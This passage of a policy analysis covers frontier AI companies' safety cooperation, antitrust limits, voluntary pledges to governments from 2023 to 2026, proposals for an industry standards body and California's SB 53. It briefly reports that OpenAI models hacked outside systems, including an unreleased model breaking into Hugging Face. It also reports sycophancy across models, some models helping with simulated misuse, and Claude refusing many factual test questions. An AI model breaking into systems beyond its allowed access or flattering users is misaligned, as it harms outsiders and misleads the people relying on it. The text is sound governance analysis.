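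Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, suggests that the talks were about cooperating on safety, not a general agreement to slow down. If so, Altman and Amodei could both be right, because companies probably don't need a waiver to compare tests but might well need one to agree on how fast to build.

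Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said no company had asked for one, but that the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, also thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

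By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some critics doubted the companies' motives, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Companies that coordinate also risk private lawsuits. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself. As evidence of an agreement, they cite Amodei's essay and the public support it received the same day from Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

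That looks like weak evidence, because praising an essay isn't the same as agreeing to delay a product. But the case could discourage cooperation. Even if the Justice Department published helpful guidance, a court hearing a private case could treat it as persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower solution: an antitrust exception for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. In early November the Senate still hadn't begun debating its version of that bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The existing law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information expires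 on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

Most of the experts on the Chamber of Commerce's November panel opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. These letters seem the best immediate option. A developer could describe a joint test in detail, explain which decisions each company would still make alone, and get an answer before starting. A letter would help less with an agreement to slow down, the kind of cooperation that most needs legal protection.

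### Cooperation outside the Forum

Companies can also work together directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other's testers could study the underlying models. They published their findings on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

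Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved well in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It also found some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in nearly all the models from both companies.

Those findings were useful because each company had tests and habits that the other lacked. A developer can become so used to its own model's faults that it stops looking for them, while a rival has a strong incentive to look. But neither company had to delay a product, since the models were already on the market. Letting other labs examine a model before deployment was among the least popular ideas in the 2023 expert survey.

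Competition also limited the cooperation. That same summer, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The exercise was a poor model for routine checks because both companies chose what to test and what to publish, and a company that expected bad results could decline to take part.

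By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a shared standards body. Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

Practices can also spread without agreement. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" avoids the antitrust problem because each company acts alone. It probably works best for inexpensive practices that recruits can see.

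The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He likes the mechanism but considers Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some candidates may mention a safety practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about what attracts good staff.

### Does consensus settle for what everyone already does?

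Critics often say that industry bodies recommend only what their members already do. This criticism could apply to the Forum, because its first brief on evaluations set out to document practices common to its members. If five members want a stricter test and the sixth finds it too expensive, the easiest compromise is vaguer wording. Outsiders may then mistake a recommendation set largely by the least willing member for the best that anyone can do.

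The multilingual brief is a good reply to this, because in it the Forum described a serious weakness in current safety work and asked for tests that hardly anyone runs. Writing down common practice also has some value, because new developers can quickly learn what older companies took years to work out, and employees can cite it when their own company does less.

The Forum's texts also leave members free to do more, which matters legally as well as for safety. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies not to exceed a common level of safety could cause similar legal trouble. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that a joint decision not to deploy safety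 measures could look like a conspiracy to keep quality down.

Still, the criticism is mostly right about expensive practices. Members can recommend better tests in Telugu without paying for them, and the Forum hasn't asked any member to say when it will pay. In the Alder and Birch example, each company benefits from confidence that the other will adopt the safeguard, and a list of recommendations provides little of that. The Forum could provide more by listing, next to each practice, the members that already follow it. The members wouldn't have to agree on anything new, and a company missing from the list would have to explain why.

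## What have companies promised governments?

Since July 2023, frontier AI developers have made several joint pledges to governments, with rival companies making the same promise on the same day. Each company can see what the others have agreed to, and one that breaks its word embarrasses a president or prime minister, which gives it some reason to keep it. The pledges differ most in how easily an outsider could tell whether a company has kept them.

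### The first pledges, in 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to:

1. test models before release, with their own staff and outside red teams
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
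5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what significant new models can and can't do
7. prioritise research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

The sixth commitment was the most useful to outsiders, because they could check whether a company had published a report with each new model. The seventh and eighth are almost impossible to break, since a company with one research team could say it was prioritising the subject. The commitments included no deadlines or inspections, and they applied only to models more powerful than any on the market that summer. Researchers who later scored the companies found uneven compliance.

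Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Several of the new signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, weren't frontier developers, so the commitments' coverage of frontier developers grew less than the number of signatories suggests.

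The British government made a narrower request in September 2023, when the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all done so by 27 October, five days before the summit, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

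The six companies only had to describe what they were doing or planned to do, and nobody checked the descriptions. But the request was for a specific document with an obvious deadline, and all six produced one within weeks.

### Seoul and the published framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

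Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and what the company would do to stay below them. In the extreme case, the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies also had to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, although they could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

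The Seoul commitments had no penalty either, but they had a more visible effect on what companies did than the general promises of 2023. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, around the deadline, though xAI labelled its a draft. The twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 all came from Seoul signatories.

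Some of those companies might have published a framework anyway, since their competitors had, but the cluster of dates suggests that the deadline mattered. A journalist could check a company's website on the day of the Paris summit and report that the framework was missing. Once the frameworks existed, researchers could also count and score what was in them. A promise to prioritise research is harder to check because there is no date by which a company has clearly failed to keep it.

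The companies were better at publishing a document than at including the most demanding commitments. The Seoul text called for thresholds and a willingness to stop, but several of the twelve frameworks METR compared lacked one or the other. Eight signatories, including the three Chinese ones, were not in the comparison.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more open about what their models can do, much as American companies did in 2023. Their pledge lacks the most effective feature of the Seoul commitments, a deadline for each company to publish a framework with thresholds. That is a serious gap, given how capable Chinese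 open-weight models are.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Business Today's *Trump's AI push* names Sam Altman instead of Brockman, but Altman was giving a speech at an OpenAI event that day. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, didn't sign.

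The text fits on one page and commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Controls:** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
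- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

This structure is sensible, and banks have long used a similar one. The mention of training also matters because it covers unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

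The content of each layer is much vaguer than the structure. The signatories described the controls as "robust" but didn't define the word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also named no common auditor or single method of testing. One company's auditor might therefore spend a month attacking its test environments while another's interviews a few managers.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, observes that many developers already have internal safety teams. The second layer may therefore require little new from them, but having a safety team doesn't guarantee that anyone listens to it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) says that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the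 company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's best answer to that problem is the board committee, provided staff can reach it without going through the same executives.

Business Today notes that companies choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the audit results. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reports that the accord's four layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it is hard to draw much confidence from an unpublished audit.

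The signatories also disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei had called for slower development that month, but none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may build. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The text is compatible with both views, since it says that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time".

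### The milestones of 3 December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some. This is what CNA reports from the White House statement, with what an outsider will be able to see:

| Due | Step | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Only if the company announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company names the auditor |
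| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only if the company reports it |

The last step is less firm than the others, because the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold the meeting. There is no date for a first audit or for publishing one.

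The order of the steps is also a little odd, because each company must hire an auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. The auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own work.

Suppose Alder, the invented company from the earlier examples, had signed the accord. It hires a small consultancy on 30 December and gives it two weeks with one model. The consultancy finds six weak controls and tells the board committee, which has two fixed and postpones the rest. Alder has met every milestone. It has arguably broken the accord itself, which requires the committee to ensure that the company fixes what the auditor finds, but nobody outside Alder would know.

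Officials could make the milestones more meaningful by reporting which companies have met them. According to Crowell & Moring, the task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February, immediately after the second deadline. Even a list of the six companies and their auditors would be useful.

### The Paris call

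On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a meeting with about 50 representatives of governments, companies, research and civil society. It ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the US government did not sign. Neither did the Chinese government, Google or Meta.

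The companies promised more openness in Paris than they had in Washington. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models agreed to tell the public about their systems' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate those systems, build ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight.

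All the signatories, including governments, agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This could be the most valuable promise of 2026, because researchers who want to compare two companies' biological tests now have to search through system cards that report different things in different ways. Its value depends heavily on who decides what counts as sensitive, since a company could withhold almost any embarrassing result by calling it sensitive.

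In Paris, governments also made promises, which is unusual for a document of this kind. They plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The signatories will also study whether to create an international mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement contains no timetable or sanctions. The presidency also described the call as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind an international response to the risks of advanced models. That description overstates the call's novelty, because twice as many companies had done much the same in Seoul two years earlier, and with a deadline.

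### Did companies sign the Dumfries House Principles?

King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions between American and European leaders, ran confidential talks afterwards. On 4 December the foundation published ten principles, which the king launched at Buckingham Palace.

Reports differ on the companies' role. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, says only that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "on hand" when the foundation published the text. The National also lists Microsoft and Amazon among the guests.

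The foundation's announcement, in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), mentions no signatures. The foundation describes a framework for judging choices and asking the right questions, and says it does not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. It is safest to say that several companies helped develop the principles and publicly supported them. A company that later ignored a principle could reasonably say it had never signed a commitment.

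The principles are broad. AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans must always stay in control, and AI should serve people and the environment. The most specific line The National quotes is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court would need to know what share is proportionate and which harms a developer should have foreseen before it could apply this standard.

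John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now had to put them into practice. That means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and making sure somebody can step in when things go wrong. This is the hardest part, and the companies haven't promised to finish it by any date.

### The pledges side by side

| Pledge | Companies | How precise | Dates | Public proof required |
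|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Mixed | None | Reports on significant new models |
| UK request, September 2023 | 6 | Clear about the document, loose about its contents | Before the November summit | A safety policy |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Fairly precise | February 2025 | A safety framework |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Mostly general | None for a framework | A general promise of openness |
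| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Precise structure, vague content | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An announced process for controls, but no audit results |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 10 | Fairly precise about disclosure | None | Known risks and non-sensitive test results |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No agreed list of signatories | General | None | None specified |

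The pledges have not become steadily stricter. The Seoul pledge is still the only one that combined a detailed public document with a firm date. The Paris call asks for publication but sets no dates, while the accord sets dates and calls for little publication. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris call, so publishing a summary of their first audits in the Paris repository would add little to what they have already promised. Of these two, Google and Meta signed only the accord, so they can keep their audits private without breaking their pledge.

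### Are pledges worth having?

The clearest advantage of pledges over laws is speed. Six companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, and AI changed a great deal in that time. Pledges can also cover companies in different countries, and no single legislature could have bound all the companies that signed in Seoul.

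The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes the fullest case for the accord. It likes the accord's flexibility, especially that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Auditors might find a faulty process before it hurts anyone. If an accident does happen, their records could help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. Cato also argues that a public promise carries some force, because the Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company that breaks one.

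However, the freedom to choose an auditor can also weaken audits, because auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, and companies have a reason to look for lenient ones. Licensing auditors is one remedy. Publishing the auditor's name, access and findings would be another, and would preserve more of the flexibility that Cato values.

Critics of self-policing think auditing alone would not solve the problem. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who says the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. Pascal points out that the American people bear the consequences of those decisions. A pledge does not shift those consequences back to the company, and companies help write the pledges even though they would have to pay to meet demanding ones.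 The record partly supports this criticism. When companies could choose the wording freely, they mostly promised things they already did or could define for themselves.

Pledges seem to work reasonably well for getting companies to disclose information, but much less well for getting them to give up money or time. The Seoul commitments carried no liability, yet they led several large companies to publish thresholds and conditions for the first time. Critics later used those documents to show where the companies fell short.

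Cato also has doubts about the accord, because developers founded later will not have agreed to it and smaller companies had no say in terms that may eventually govern them. Courts might treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that would take years of lawsuits.

Nobody has said which agency decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or what the penalty for a bad audit would be. Most critics think this vagueness lets companies do too little. Cato fears that it also lets the executive branch punish, with little justification, a company it dislikes, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. A published definition of "robust" would therefore protect companies as well as the public.

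## Should the industry have its own standards body?

The companies' pledges leave words such as "robust" undefined, and nobody is responsible for defining them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that could define them. It would write and run safety tests for the most powerful models, and a model that failed might eventually be kept off the American market. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body of their own, without the government oversight Hassabis had wanted.

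### The Hassabis proposal

The proposal came after the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow. To avoid similar treatment, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

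Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a process with roughly four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", and all other models are exempt.
2. The developer shares a frontier-class model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for hacking ability, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
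4. After release, the developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that come to light.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If necessary, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

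Industry would provide most of the standards body's money, because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. The companies would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually develop secret ones so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass them.

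Thirty days is short for some of this work. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, Alder's larger simulation took four months, so a 30-day review would have to rely mostly on quicker tests or on data the developer had already collected.

A review before release would also miss models that never reach the public. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, for example. The body would need some authority over training and internal use to cover such cases.

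### Where FINRA gets its power

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that American brokerage firms fund through member fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

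FINRA gets its money and much of its expertise from the securities industry, but its power comes from law. A brokerage generally has to join before it can deal with the public, and FINRA can fine or expel a member that breaks the rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA enforces securities laws passed by Congress as well as standards developed by the industry. The SEC oversees and approves FINRA's work, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision.

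FINRA has critics even with this backing. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation and sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. Better Markets expects a similar body for AI to be even weaker without a government agency behind it.

### The plan without the government

The White House considered a federal version. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. But the draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's summary of The Information's reporting, and the plan stalled.

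Even a signed order would probably have created something weaker than FINRA, whose authority rests on acts of Congress.

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

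Stan lists three intended tasks: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Certification could make existing pledges much more specific. The September White House accord requires outside audits but doesn't specify a common method. If every certified auditor had to spend a minimum amount of time attacking a company's test environments, for example, outsiders could begin to check claims that its controls are "robust".

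The Authority doesn't appear to exist yet. Some aggregator websites say it has launched, but as of 5 December there was no sign of an announcement from the three companies or a launch report in a major news outlet. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart were still describing a FINRA for AI as an idea. The companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, so they aren't late.

### Supporters and opponents

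Despite the leading developers' public arguments, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They disagree about how much power the government should have.

Hassabis wants a body that can change its tests quickly, perhaps every quarter, and become stricter as the danger grows. Google made a similar case in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), arguing that a private body could pay market salaries and so attract people who understand frontier models. Google also wants a government agency to have the final veto, but the body the company is now planning would not give an agency one.

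Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI supported Hassabis's proposal, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Altman had already called for a US-led international forum. In September he told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed national and international standards.

Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft may fly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants the agency to have the power to block model releases from its first day. His company is helping to plan the private Authority, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing, audits and embedded evaluators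 (outside examiners who work inside a company).

Hassabis has a good reason for starting with voluntary tests, since a mandatory test that doesn't work would block safe models and approve dangerous ones. But the companies most likely to fail a voluntary test are also the most likely to skip it. Amodei's agency wouldn't have that problem if it could use its power in practice. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. The bill set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use that power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

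Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. At least in Ramzanali and Lenhart's account, he objected to a national regulator, so he might find a purely private body easier to accept.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia objects to the warnings behind these plans. In September he said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science" and that predicting it was irresponsible. His objection doesn't apply to testing models for hacking ability, and two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which includes outside audits.

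#### Smaller companies and open models

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies setting them. His complaint is reasonable, since three of his largest competitors are designing the standards body.

Makers of open-weight models have a further reason to worry, because they would struggle to meet a requirement to fix weaknesses after release. A compulsory test designed as if every developer could do this might exclude open models altogether. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, which would help them argue against such a rule but might not give them enough votes to stop it.

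Some developers also think openness makes AI safer. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. That argument is stronger for cyber defence, where many people can use a model to find and fix weaknesses, than for biological weapons, where developing a vaccine may take years.

#### People who don't trust companies to police themselves

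Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere chief executive has investors to satisfy. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it, according to Stan.

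Government control also has risks. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. June's export-control order gives this view some support, because officials froze a company's products and then settled the matter through informal talks. A standards body with its own board and published tests would at least have to treat two similar models alike.

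### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

The four arrangements differ most in what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate:

| | FINRA | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's body | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | The SEC supervises it | It is part of the government | Federal oversight | None |
| Participation | Generally compulsory for brokerages that deal with the public | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory | Voluntary |
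| Strongest penalty | Expulsion | Blocking a release | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not yet announced |

#### Membership and penalties

A developer that left the Authority could keep selling its model, whereas a brokerage that leaves FINRA loses most of its business. The Authority could withdraw its certification, but that would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or government departments insisted on certified models. Some probably would, especially banks and hospitals, but an ordinary person choosing a chatbot might never notice that the certification was gone.

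The definition of a frontier model also affects who takes part. Hassabis would update the benchmarks as AI improves and exempt everything below the frontier. This would spare small companies a lot of work, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after newer models overtake it. Hassabis told Axios that today's dangerous hacking abilities, and worse, could be in open models within 18 months.

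Google's June plan has a better definition, which would eventually cover any model that can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, regardless of age. The number of models under review would grow every year, so the body would need a process that takes fewer resources for models similar to those it has already tested.

#### Who controls the board

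Hassabis wants a majority of independent directors, while Google's plan calls only for a mix of independent directors and industry representatives. A majority matters most when a test could delay a profitable model, because the industry representatives would have a stake in the result.

Independence also depends on who appoints the directors and who can cut the budget. Members of the group planning the Authority have already considered several well-known people for chief executive, according to Stan. Even if the candidates are good, the companies would be choosing their own regulator. Setting the companies' contributions several years in advance would make it harder for them to punish a body for failing one of their models.

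#### Rules that suit the largest companies

A standards body could favour its biggest members by being too lenient with them or by setting strict requirements that only they can afford. Trump's adviser David Sacks makes the second complaint about Amodei's legislative plan. In *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, he calls the plan's requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they don't work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

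Suppose a full review costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for a company with $50 million. The body could reduce the burden on small companies by charging fees in proportion to revenue and by exempting models that clearly lack dangerous abilities. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to design the body carefully, but a weak reason not to test the few models that could help cause a catastrophe.

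The risk of leniency is harder to remove. Under Google's plan, audit reports would go to the body confidentially, and companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finalised them. Keeping some details private is sensible for security reasons. But if the companies pay for the body, help choose its leaders and are the only outsiders who see the reports, nobody else can tell whether it is doing its job.

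#### Developers in other countries

FINRA regulates firms that do business in one country, but Hassabis wants his tests to cover frontier models from any country. TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. The United States could ban American companies from hosting an untested model. It would have much more trouble stopping people from downloading the weights, and it couldn't stop anyone from using them abroad.

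Google suggests agreements under which other governments would automatically accept models that the American body had verified. This would give foreign developers a reason to take part, since one review could give them access to several markets. Foreign governments might be less keen, because they would be relying on tests that American companies had paid for and helped to write.

### What could it do that the Forum can't?

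The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance that its members don't have to follow. A standards body could turn that guidance into requirements, and Google's plan suggests drawing on the Forum's guidelines. The standards body could also run tests itself, which the Forum, with its small budget, isn't equipped to do on the same scale.

A common test would have helped Alder and Birch, which responded differently to the same unclear result. A standards body could have required a larger study from the start and told both companies to act as if their models were dangerous until the study was finished. Then Birch would not have lost time to a competitor for being careful.

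The body could also collect incident reports in a standard format and warn every member when the same failure appears at two companies. The Forum already arranges some information-sharing, but a body that certifies auditors could require them to check whether a company has left anything out of its reports.

The three companies' Authority would be in a weaker legal position if it coordinated a slowdown. Under Hassabis's plan, federal officials would oversee any decision to slow down. If the companies made that decision through their own Authority, they would face a serious antitrust risk.

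The private Authority would still be worth setting up. Its tests and auditor standards could be ready years before Congress agrees on an agency, and a future regulator could adopt the ones that work. For that to happen, the Authority would have to publish its methods and a record of which models passed and which companies withdrew. Otherwise, Alder could withdraw a week before releasing a model it expected to fail the tests, and its customers would have no way to find out.

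## Which practices have become law?

Unlike the planned Standards Authority, which a developer could leave at any time, a law is mandatory. A published safety practice can gain legal force in three ways. A statute can require it, as California's SB 53 does with safety frameworks. A regulator can accept it as proof that a company has met a broader legal duty, as the European Commission does with a code of practice. Or a court or consumer agency can hold a company to its public statements, as California's attorney general is now trying to do with OpenAI.

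### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. In its findings, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the law drew on existing industry practice. They wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough.

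The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

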